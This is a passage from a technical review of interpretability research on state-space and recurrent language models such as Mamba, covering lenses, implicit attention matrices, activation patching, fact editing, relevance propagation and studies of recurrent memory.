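| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
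| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

Reading the state scored higher than every reading of the stream on all six tasks. Scrambling the state's coordinates before reading it lowered the scores to between 0.02 and 0.16, though the poetry score fell only by half. The tuned lens beat the logit lens on only three tasks, which is not very surprising because it is trained to match the model's final prediction, and Seattle is not the final prediction.

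In the Space Needle example, Seattle ranked first in the state at layer 28 from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the stream, Seattle dropped out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then came back. A researcher who applied a lens only to the stream could therefore have concluded that the model had lost the concept. Conversely, on a question about the emerald birthstone, "May" appeared in the stream but never in the state's top 100.

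### Reading is easier than redirecting

Wang and Reid then tried to replace one concept with another. If a and b are unit-length directions for the old and new concepts, their preferred edit is

x′ = x + |x·a|(b − a)

The absolute value makes the edit point towards b even when x·a is negative. When applied to Mamba-2's state alone, the edit put the new concept among the top five predictions in 258 of 335 trials, while the reversed edit did so in none.

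An edit can make a model say a word without making it reason with that word. If an edit replaces Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, the answer should be "Isaac", but edited models often said "Newton". An earlier version of the edit, without the absolute value, redirected such answers in only 1 of 90 trials when applied to Mamba-2's state, no better than random directions. The model also still answered correctly all 37 questions it had originally gotten right after up to ten of the directions that the lens had picked out were removed from its state. The lens found concepts in Mamba-2's state, but these tests are little evidence that the model relied on those directions to answer.

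In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, while editing the state and the stream together produced it in none. Paulo and colleagues saw a less extreme version of this when they combined the two. The Mamba-3 result also depends on the edit, since without the absolute value the counts were 12 for the state alone and 14 for both. Wang and Reid could not identify the cause.

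### Hybrid models

Wang and Reid's hybrid was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention and a mixture of experts. On its residual stream, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on only one of the six tasks. Reading the state as well as the stream worked better than reading the stream alone on four tasks, although neither reading covers the data that attention stores about earlier tokens. When they inserted a concept into the state and supplied the beginning of an answer, the concept was the model's top prediction in 93 of 99 trials, compared with none when they inserted it into the stream. The same test on the state of the pure Mamba-2 model succeeded in only 4 of 99 trials, so a method that works on one recurrent model may fail on another that uses the same kind of layer.

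Other results on hybrids still come from the residual stream or from what layers add to it. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that a probe for harmful requests trained on a Llama transformer also worked on Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2 after they rotated one model's activation space to match the other's. They also found that steering directions were more reliable when estimated from a layer's output than from the accumulated stream. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) trained SAEs on a Qwen3.5 hybrid and used them to turn probes into steering vectors. Its subtitle, "One Agency Axis, Not Five Traits", is a warning that vectors built for separate traits may all push the model in much the same direction.

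## Tracing information in state-space models without attention maps

Lenses and probes can show that a recurrent model represents Seattle at some point in a text, but not which token the information came from or which layer moved it. To investigate this in a transformer, researchers usually look at attention patterns first. Mamba doesn't compute these, so researchers have derived a substitute from its equations and looked for new places to apply activation patching.

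### Inside a Mamba block

A Mamba model is a stack of identical blocks, which do the work of both the attention layers and the feed-forward layers in a transformer. Each block reads the residual stream and adds its output back to it, in four steps:

1. Two matrices, W_a and W_g, each turn the token's vector into one with twice as many entries. The first vector continues along the main path, and the second becomes the gate.
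2. On the main path, a short convolution replaces each entry with a weighted sum of its values at the current token and the three before it. A smooth relative of ReLU called SiLU follows.
3. Each entry, or channel, then updates a small state of its own and reads an output from it.
4. The block multiplies that output by the gate (after another SiLU), applies a third matrix, W_o, and adds the result to the residual stream.

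In one channel, the third step is

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

The first line is the usual state update. A_t, B_t and C_t all depend on the current token. C_t determines what the channel reads from the state, and D passes some of the input directly to the output. The entries of A_t lie between 0 and 1, so old information fades.

Information can therefore move between tokens only through the convolution, which moves it a few positions at most, and the state, which can carry it any distance.

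### The implicit attention matrix

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled the state update. If the state starts empty, then h_1 = B_1 x_1, h_2 = A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2, and so on. Leaving out the D term, the output at token i is

y_i = Σ_(j≤i) α_ij x_j, where α_ij = C_i A_i A_(i-1) … A_(j+1) B_j

The number α_ij is analogous to an attention weight because it measures how strongly the input at token j contributes to the output at token i.

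Take a channel whose state is a single number, with inputs 3, 4 and 2 and these coefficients:

| Token | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 |

The state is 3 after the first token, 0.5 × 3 + 4 = 5.5 after the second and 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.4 after the third. The third output is 2 × 5.4 = 10.8. The formula for α gives the matrix:

| Output at | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
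|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 |

The last row gives 0.8 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10.8 again.

These weights can be negative and don't add up to one, because Mamba has no softmax. The weight of token 1 on token 3 also includes the factor A_2, which depends on token 2. If A_2 had been zero, the channel would have lost token 1 permanently, whereas an attention head can read any earlier token it still has access to.

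There are also far too many of these matrices to read, because every channel has its own. Ali and colleagues note that a small vision version of Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads. One of their methods averages the matrices across all of a layer's channels to get a readable map, but positive and negative weights can cancel out in the average.

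The size of the state limits what the matrix can contain. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) derives the limit for Mamba-2, a later version in which many channels share a head. If a head's state has N coordinates per channel and a text is split at any point, the weights from the earlier part to the later part form a block of rank at most N, with the coefficients fixed at their values for that text. The rank is limited because every later token reads a mixture of the same N stored quantities. Attention can exceed this rank.

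The matrix leaves out much of the block. The convolution comes before it, so the input at "Lucas" already contains some information from the preceding tokens, and the inputs that follow contain some from "Lucas". The gate comes after it, so a large weight may have no effect if the gate is near zero. The matrix also describes only one text, since changing a word changes A, B and C as well as x. It is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but researchers need interventions to test them.

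### Following names through Mamba-370m

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, tested a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters on the task that researchers had used to find a circuit in GPT-2 small. Their prompts used three names. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, then Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, and the prompt stops before the recipient's name, which should be "Lucas". The model completed about 96% of these prompts correctly.

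Researchers replaced each layer's input at each token with its value from a prompt in which one name was different. Layers 0 and 39 (counting from 0) mattered most. To find which layers move information between tokens, they corrupted the input to every layer's convolution, which also corrupts the state downstream, and then restored one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 15 and 39 were in every set of restored layers, but layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, so it seems mostly to process each token in place.

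The convolution in layer 39 shifts each name forward by one position, so "Lucas" enters the state at the following token. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first noticed this in similarities between states, which are weak evidence, and then confirmed it by patching the convolution's weights for each offset separately. They don't know why the model does this.

They then tried to control the answer by averaging, for each name, the inputs to layer 39's state update at the position after the name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's switched the model's preference to the new name more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the layer represents names as directions and reads them at that position. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but those from the second sentence worked much less well in the first sentence. Some earlier layer must therefore have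 already marked a name as repeated.

Patching every connection separately would have been slow, so they also used edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from gradients. For a connection from layer i to layer j, the estimate is

effect ≈ (o_i* − o_i) · ∂M/∂u_j

where o_i and o_i* are layer i's outputs on the normal and corrupted prompts, u_j is layer j's input, and M is the measure of performance. The usual method adds these estimates over all token positions. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso kept the positions separate, because in Mamba it matters a great deal whether a connection carries information at a name or one token later. They ranked the connections and searched for the smallest set that preserved 85% accuracy. In the resulting circuit, removing everything that layer 39 sends to positions other than the last reduced accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

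This partial circuit shows where the names go, but not how the layers before 39 detect the repetition or how the later ones turn layer 39's output into a word. Researchers have named a role for each group of heads in GPT-2's circuit, but not yet for most of Mamba's layers. The evidence also comes from only one small model and four sentence templates.

### Locating and editing facts

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size. They gave the model a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", swapped Jordan for Pelé so that the answer changed from basketball to soccer, and then restored one activation at a time from the original run. They scored each restoration as

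(p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

where p is the probability of "basketball". A score of 1 means that the single activation brought back the whole answer.

Across 400 facts, restoring the residual stream worked at two sites, as in GPT models: the last token of the subject ("Jordan") in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the late layers. The switch between them came at about layer 46. The outputs of the state update mattered only at the second site, much like attention outputs in a transformer.

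In transformers, feed-forward layers matter at the subject's last token but not at the end of the prompt, which is one reason researchers think facts are recalled there. Sharma and colleagues found no component of the Mamba block that behaved this way. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak. When they blocked different paths through the block, the output matrix W_o mattered most at both positions.

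They next changed facts in the weights with ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues had developed for GPT models. For example, an edit might make the model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". ROME treats a weight matrix W as a table that returns a value for each key. The key k is the matrix's input at the subject, here "Emmanuel Macron". ROME uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model give the new answer, then adds a rank-one matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v. A good edit should still work when the prompt is reworded, and the model should still complete "Joe Biden is the President of" with "the United States".

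On 2,000 such edits, ROME worked in Mamba with any of the three matrices, over a range of early and middle layers. Editing W_o gave the best results overall, while edits to the gate's matrix failed abruptly at some middle layers. Developers can therefore use ROME to correct facts in a state-space model. But because edits succeed in so many places, a successful edit is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact there.

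The two architectures also retrieve facts in similar ways. For some relations, a single linear formula can replace everything the model does after reading the subject. The formula retrieved more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. Sharma and colleagues speculate that this similarity comes from reading text in order, because any model that does so cannot recognise the subject before reaching its end.

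### Cutting one connection at a time

Researchers can test whether information passes between two tokens in a transformer by setting the attention weight between them to zero. Sharma and colleagues found this hard in Mamba because the convolution and the nonlinear function after it have already mixed the tokens, so they replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average value. This stopped the token from influencing any later one through that layer. Blocking the subject this way at layers 43 to 48 reduced the probability of the right answer, which agreed with the patching results.

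In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) cut individual connections between tokens in Mamba, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and several transformers by setting α_ij to zero, nine layers at a time. Their main comparison used 672 facts that all the models in it had completed correctly. In every model, cutting the connection from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer. This supports Sharma and colleagues' speculation with evidence from many more models.

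Other connections depended on the architecture. GPT-2 and nearly all the Llama 3 and Mistral models relied heavily on the first token of the text, but the Mamba models did not. GPT-2 also needed the words for the relation ("is owned by") in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models needed them in later ones. Sharma and colleagues had found that blocking these words mattered in Mamba's early middle layers. The two results may be compatible, because Sharma and colleagues blocked the words from reaching any later token, while Endy and colleagues blocked them only from reaching the last. In the second case, the relation could still reach the last token through the tokens in between.

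In Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, knocking out the last token's connection to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the right answer, which is still unexplained. In Mamba, the probability rose to nearly 1 regardless of its starting value. Those layers may normally suppress the right answer. But Endy and colleagues acknowledge that knockouts put the model in an unnatural condition that could itself cause changes. That seems plausible here because the probability rose to the same value from any starting point.

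They also tried a knockout that has no equivalent in transformers. Some of Mamba's channels forget quickly and others slowly, depending on the learned weights behind A. Cutting only the slowest third of the channels between the subject and the last token had much the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fastest third had almost no effect. One would expect this from the equations, so the result mostly confirms that the intervention works as intended.

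The knockout does not change the convolution or the gate. If other layers and models shift information forward as layer 39 of Mamba-370m does, information from a subject's final token may enter the state one position late, and cutting the subject's own connections would miss some of it. A knockout that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that no information flowed.

### Relevance propagation needed new rules

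Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a model's output score among the input tokens in one backward pass. Its central requirement is that the total stays the same from layer to layer, or a layer could inflate or shrink a token's apparent importance. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) applied the simplest rule, which multiplies each input by its gradient, and found that the total changed at three places in the Mamba block: the SiLU function, the state update and the gate.

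The gate is the simplest example of the problem. Suppose the main path computes 2x and the gate computes x, so the output is 2x². At x = 3 the output is 18, but the gradient is 4x = 12, and multiplying it by the input gives 36, twice the output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat half of the output as a constant during the backward pass, which halves the gradient and restores the total to 18. They also treat σ(x) as a constant at the SiLU, which computes x·σ(x), and A, B and C as constants at the state update.

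They compared the totals with the output scores in a Mamba that classified film reviews and in a vision model built from Mamba layers. The simple rule's totals were far from the scores, while the new rules' totals were close. They also report that their explanations were much better than those based on the implicit attention matrix. But a correct total is only a minimum requirement, since there are many ways to divide 18 among the tokens. And because the method holds A, B and C fixed, it can't explain why the model kept one token in its state and let another fade. Attribution graphs have the same weakness when they hold attention patterns fixed.

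The new rules are easy to reuse, since they only change which quantities the gradient passes through. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues expect them to work in other architectures that multiply one path by another.

### The same intervention, different mechanisms

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small models of seven architectures on associative recall. Each text lists pairs of keys and values and ends with one of the keys, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3. The researchers replaced the relevant key earlier in the text with a wrong one, then restored the original activations at the input to the second layer, one position at a time.

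The position that brings the answer back reveals the mechanism. A model that uses induction has already stored "C" at the token "3" by the end of the first layer, so restoring that token should be enough. If restoring the final "C" is enough instead, the first layer has done the whole job. These are the probabilities of the correct answer, in percent, for the largest models:

| Architecture | No change | Wrong key | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
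|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100 | 4.8 | 100 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that has no softmax. DeltaNet resembles the recurrent layers in Qwen3.5 but has no gating. The other two architectures, H3 and BaseConv, failed to learn the task.

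Arora and colleagues went on to show that Mamba does use induction, although the table alone suggests that both Mamba and DeltaNet form the association only at the last position. When they restored the output of the first layer's short convolution at the next key, the answer came back in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned anything. In the example, the convolution gathers "C" and "3" together at "F". The state then carries the pair forward, and the model retrieves it at the final "C" within the same layer. Arora and colleagues count this as induction because the model first associates the key with its value and later looks the pair up.

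The convolution is essential for this. Mamba failed when its convolution covered only the current token and succeeded when it also covered the previous one. These toy models also place information one position late, as layer 39 of the pretrained Mamba-370m does with names. Mamba's induction circuit on ordinary text has a similar off-by-one pattern.

Yet the architecture alone does not determine which mechanism a model learns. Arora and colleagues built a second task in which keys and values belong to a tree and need not be adjacent. Mamba scored 93.4% on this task without convolution, and restoring the activations at the value now recovered most of its performance. It had learned induction across two layers, as transformers do. These models were all small and trained on artificial data, so the mechanisms of a large language model may be more mixed.

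### Function vectors

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025; published in the ACL's Findings in 2026), Wang, Tse and Zhu compared pretrained models of about a billion parameters, focusing on function vectors. If a prompt gives several countries with their capitals, some attention heads in a transformer produce an output at the last token that represents the task. Averaging a head's output over many such prompts gives its function vector. Adding the vectors of the right heads to a prompt with no examples can make the model name capitals.

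Adding function vectors worked in the transformers and in Mamba. In two hybrids, Hymba and Zamba2, most of the improvement came from the attention heads, although Hymba did best when the researchers also steered its Mamba layers. Adding function vectors made little difference in Mamba-2. However, replacing the outputs of the selected heads with an average hurt Mamba-2 about as much as the other models, so those heads do contribute to its performance. Wang and colleagues suggest that each of Mamba-2's many heads may be too small to hold a whole task.

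The difference may have a simpler cause. Mamba has no separate heads, so the researchers treated each layer as a single head. Steering one "head" therefore changes a whole layer in Mamba but only a small part of one in Mamba-2. The models were also trained on different data. The result shows that a standard procedure for finding function vectors fails on Mamba-2, but it is weaker evidence that Mamba-2 learns tasks from examples in a different way.

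In every architecture, function vectors helped the model recall facts such as capitals and currencies, but had smaller and less consistent effects when it had to judge a passage, for instance by its sentiment.

### What to patch in a state-space model

Since patching needs only matched inputs, a measurable output and activations that researchers can replace, it moved to Mamba readily. What they had to change was the list of points to patch:

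| Point to patch | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block input or output | Whether the layer matters at this token | Layer 39 in the names task |
| Convolution, one offset at a time | Movement between neighbouring tokens | Names and keys that arrive one position late |
| Input to the state update | What a token writes into the state | Swapping one name for another |
| State after a given token | Whether the state still carries what the answer needs | Names held until the last token |
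| One entry of the implicit matrix | One route between two tokens | Subject to last token in factual recall |
| Gate | What the token itself lets through | Weak early effects in factual recall |

In a hybrid model, all of these have to be examined, along with the attention heads. The order of work also matters, because patching whole layers is quick but, on its own, would have led Arora and colleagues to the wrong account of Mamba.

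The state is the hardest of these to patch precisely. Mamba's state combines information from the whole text so far, so replacing it replaces all of that information at once. A transformer's residual stream has a separate activation for each token, even if that activation includes information from others. To change only the part of Mamba's state that came from one token, a researcher must first work out how the state stores it.

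## Interpreting the memory of recurrent networks

A recurrent layer's state mixes everything the layer has kept from the text in one fixed set of numbers, and each later token sees only part of it. In Gated DeltaNet, whose state is a matrix S of values stored under keys, a token reads the state with a query vector q:

o_t = S_tᵀ q_t

Suppose the layer stores v₁ under the key k₁ and then v₂ under k₂. Both keys have length one and their dot product is 0.6. Nothing fades (α = 1), and each write fully erases what was under its key (β = 1). A query equal to k₂ returns exactly v₂. A query equal to k₁ returns 0.64v₁ + 0.6v₂, because the keys overlap, so the second write erased part of v₁ and the query also retrieves part of v₂. What a later token gets from the state therefore depends on its query. A value that no later query matches has no effect on the output, even if a probe can read it from the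 matrix.

### Memory cells that track quotes and indentation

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older recurrent design, has a simpler memory. Its update is

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) + i_t ⊙ g_t

where c is the memory, g is the proposed new content, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the old memory to keep and how much new content to add. Because the gates act on each entry separately, nobody could rotate this memory without changing how the network behaves, as one can with a transformer's residual stream. This is a good reason to study single entries, or cells.

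Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux source code. One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character until the next newline. Other cells switched on inside quotations or comments, or grew stronger with deeper indentation in code. Training passed error signals back at most 100 characters, yet one cell kept track of a quotation about 230 characters long. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

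The gate values are consistent with this interpretation. Some cells had forget gates above 0.9 almost all the time, so they kept their contents nearly intact. The best LSTM also predicted text better than a model that used only the previous 20 characters, particularly for characters that require long-range information. But the cells are selected examples, and a cell that tracks quotations may not cause the network to close them.

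### Searching for fixed points

Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the Black Box* (2013) studies the state as a whole instead. If a network holds something in memory, its state should stay roughly where it is until new input arrives. Their procedure looks for such resting places, and for a network that updates in steps it goes as follows:

1. Hold the input constant, so that the next state is a function F of the current state h alone.
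2. Run the trained network on its task and record the states it visits, to use as starting points.
3. From each one, use gradient descent to find a state that minimises q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖². If q is zero, the state is a fixed point. If q is merely small, the state drifts slowly.
4. Compute the Jacobian J at that point, the matrix that turns a small displacement δ into Jδ one step later.
5. Read the eigenvalues of J. Displacements shrink along directions where the eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size and grow where it is larger. Where it is close to 1 they persist, so the network can use those directions as memory.

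A network with one unit and the update h_t = tanh(2h_(t-1)) can store one bit. The update has fixed points at 0 and at about ±0.96. Its slope is 2 at 0, so the state moves away from there, and about 0.17 at the other two points, so the state settles at one of them.

Sussillo and Barak trained a larger network to store the sign of the latest pulse on each of three inputs. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs, and unstable points between them that guided the state from one memory to another. These points explain the whole computation without assigning a meaning to any single unit.

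The procedure would run on a state-space model, but it would reveal less. With constant input, a Mamba channel's update is linear, and if every entry of A is below 1, it has exactly one fixed point. The channel therefore cannot store a bit by settling into one of two stable states. It can retain information only by letting it decay slowly, and researchers can calculate the rate of decay from A without any search.

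### A planner that plays Sokoban

The most complete account of a recurrent network's memory concerns a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to find plans inside this type of network and changed its behaviour by altering those plans (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*). Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of how the network stores and builds a plan (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*).

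The network has three convolutional LSTM layers, so its state has the same layout as the board, with 32 channels per layer and one number per square in each channel. It runs the layers three times before each move. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as path channels. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the player will push it right.

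They read the planning procedure from the convolution weights:

1. Weights that detect boxes and targets activate the path channels next to them.
2. Other weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour continuing straight over turning.
3. Walls produce negative values. The same extension weights carry these back along the path and cancel its last few steps, so another route can take over.
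4. Where two directions compete for one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Interventions support this account. When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 channels that are not path channels reduced it by only 10.5%. On one level, they forced the negative values at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. They found the same main mechanisms in four networks trained from other random seeds.

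Editing the box channels changed the player's move in 86.3% of trials, compared with 82.5% for a probe of box movements. For the player's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

The network's design made it much easier to interpret. Researchers could compare each channel with the board, whereas a language model's state has no board to compare it with. The convolutions also let them read the weights much as others had read curve detectors in image models. Even so, 21 channels had no clear meaning.

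### A sequence stored in layers

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied a case that is harder to interpret than single cells or path channels. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, they trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM, to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. GRUs of every size tested repeated at least 95% of sequences exactly.

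The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own set of directions in the state. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to a position. They then replaced one position's coordinates with those from the state for another sequence. If the idea was right, the GRU would repeat the original sequence with the other sequence's token in that position. They next tried the same test with pairs of neighbouring tokens. Neither worked on the smallest networks.

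They then noticed that in the small GRUs all the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an "onion" representation. To change a token, they subtracted its vector and added the new one, both scaled for that position. These are the percentages of successful edits:

| Assumed storage | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 512 units | 1,024 units |
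|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Separate directions for each pair | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Same directions, different scales | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Their toy model shows how this works. Each token enters the state at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. If a and c are perpendicular vectors for two tokens, the sequence "c a c" becomes

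h = 1c + 0.4a + 0.16c = 1.16c + 0.4a

The largest component is c, so the model outputs "c" and subtracts 1c. That leaves 0.4a + 0.16c, so it outputs "a" and subtracts 0.4a. The remaining 0.16c gives the last "c". The scale has to shrink by more than half from each token to the next, or the later tokens together could outweigh the current one.

A standard SAE would probably miss this structure. It might learn entries for a and c, but one would already need to know the scales to infer from a strength of 1.16 for c that "c" came first and third. The training objective also barely penalizes dropping later tokens. Omitting the third token from the reconstruction adds an error of only 0.16², or about 0.03, compared with 1 for the first. Csordás and colleagues did not train an SAE, so this is an inference from how SAEs work, but their probe results are consistent with it. On the 64-unit networks,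 a linear probe scored 1% and a small nonlinear one 4%, while a probe that removed one token at a time scored 97%.

These were tiny networks trained on an artificial task, and the larger ones used separate directions for each position. An onion also works only when a model has to recall its tokens in order. When the researchers stopped feeding each output back to the GRU as its next input, the 64-unit networks stored pairs of tokens in separate directions. Csordás and colleagues suspect that onion-like storage could arise in state-space models and transformers but did not test this. Successful edits alone would not establish it, because edits that assumed an onion also worked well on networks with separate directions for each position (last row of the table). They attribute this to the gates, which close in sequence in the large networks too.

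### WriteSAE: a dictionary of matrices

The SAEs for Qwen3.5 described earlier read the residual stream. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, a single-author preprint, instead trains a dictionary on the state inside a recurrent layer. In Gated DeltaNet, that state follows

S_t = α_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The last term is the current token's write to the state. It is a rank-1 matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. Young requires every dictionary entry to be a rank-1 matrix p_i r_iᵀ as well, with p_i acting as a key and r_i as a value, so that an entry can take the place of a write. Each entry then needs only 256 numbers rather than 16,384. An ordinary SAE could treat the state as one long list of numbers, but its entries would be arbitrary matrices that might combine several writes.

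The test of an entry has four steps:

1. Find a token at which the entry is active.
2. Remove the model's own write from the state and insert the entry, scaled by its strength.
3. Run the rest of the model and measure how far its final predictions have moved from the original ones, using KL divergence (0 means no change).
4. Repeat with nothing in place of the write, and again with a random rank-1 matrix.

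Young ran this test on one head in each of three layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, the learned entry changed the predictions less than deleting the write did. The same was true at 88.1% of 2,500 positions in Mamba-2-370M, with entries shaped to fit that model's writes.

Doing better than deletion is a fairly weak test. In layer 1 of the Qwen model, the median divergence was 2.07 with the learned entry, 2.82 with the write deleted and 3.58 with a random matrix, so the entry was the best of the three but still a poor copy of the original write. The matrix shape also mattered less than one might expect. Young trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state and replaced each of its entries with the closest rank-1 matrix. This did as well as WriteSAE on the main Qwen head (91.4% against 91.3%) but worse on Mamba-2 (76.3% against 82.9%).

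Because the state is linear, Young could also derive how much an entry should change a token's score at a later position:

change ≈ G (p_i · q_t)(r_i · u)

G is the fraction that remains after the forget gates in between, q_t is the later token's query, and u is the output direction for the token in question. For eight entries in the Qwen model, this formula explained a median of 98% of the variation in the measured changes. When Young used it to choose new directions to write, it correctly predicted whether a token's score would rise or fall in 84.6% of trials, but the predicted sizes of the changes correlated only weakly with the measured ones (0.16).

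Larger edits could still control the text. Young wrote a chosen direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the normal strength, to promote tokens that the model had ranked between 100th and 1,000th. The share of continuations containing these tokens rose from a third to 100%. Across all types of target token, the share rose only from 8.3% to 25%. Young believes this is the first reported steering of such a recurrent state, but Paulo and colleagues had already steered the states of Mamba and RWKV.

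The preprint also reports several failures. In Qwen3.5-4B, the learned entries beat deletion at only 48% of 600 positions, which is chance level, even though that dictionary reconstructed the state more accurately than the one for the smaller model. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't ensure that an entry can replace a write. Replacement was also close to chance on RWKV-7. The score formula failed on Mamba-2 and on the 4B model, and the text-editing method had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials.

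When Young retrained the dictionary from a different random seed, fewer than 1% of its entries recurred. Ordinary SAEs are also unstable in this way, but less so. WriteSAE shows that researchers can build and test a dictionary for a recurrent state, but its entries are not yet a reliable list of what the state contains.

### What deleting a probe's direction can prove

Probes are a simpler way to study memory, and researchers often check a probe by deleting the direction it found. If the model then fails at its task, they conclude that it needed the information in that direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test is unsound. Suppose a network stores the same value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the first coordinate disables the probe, but a new probe can read y from the second. Jiang deleted the probe's direction in a small Mamba trained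 to track whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and a new probe was as accurate as the old one (0.988 against 0.987).

A better test is to delete a direction, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance or a set limit is reached. In a pretrained Mamba fine-tuned on the same task, deleting one direction had reduced accuracy by 0.02%. Deleting 256 directions this way removed 89% of the model's accuracy above chance, compared with about 1% for 256 random directions. Even repeated deletion was usually incomplete in the pretrained models. It also removes only what linear probes can read, so a sequence stored in an onion representation could survive.

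Jiang's experiments used the residual stream, but the objection also applies to recurrent states. When Wang and Reid deleted directions from Mamba-2's state without harming its answers, the concepts may still have been readable from other directions.

Where a model represents information can also depend on the task. In Jiang's study, when small Mamba models tracked odd and even counts or combined permutations, probes could read the running result well only at the last layer, whereas transformers built it up gradually. When the models tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the transformers represented the answer from the first layer and Mamba built it up gradually. Removing Mamba's short convolution lowered performance on permutations by 12.6 percentage points but had no significant effect on brackets, so the convolution that Arora and colleagues found essential for associative recall may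 matter little for some other tasks. Jiang presents the layer pattern only as the observation that prompted the study, and attempts to turn it into a predictive rule failed. Still, the three tasks show that a layer pattern measured on one task may not hold for the same architecture on another.

In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) found a related problem in Mamba-2. Mamba computes a number Δ for each token, which determines how strongly the token writes to the state. Δ tends to be high at the start of a text and at newlines, a pattern they call a state sink. In Mamba-2 2.7B, they used Δ to pick out 254 heads, about 5% of the total, that responded specifically to the start of a text. The model normally found a fact in a 1,024-token text in 30 out of 30 trials, but with these heads silenced it found the fact in none.

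The probe can miss important heads. Jiang and Zhang used a different rule to pick another 254 heads, only 13 of which the probe had also picked, and silencing these raised the model's prediction error at least as much. They then removed the shared heads from both sets and compared each remaining set with random heads, in two sizes of model and on two kinds of prediction. Both sets had a clear effect in one of the four comparisons, but only one set did in each of the other three. These results are weaker evidence for two separate circuits than the small overlap suggests.

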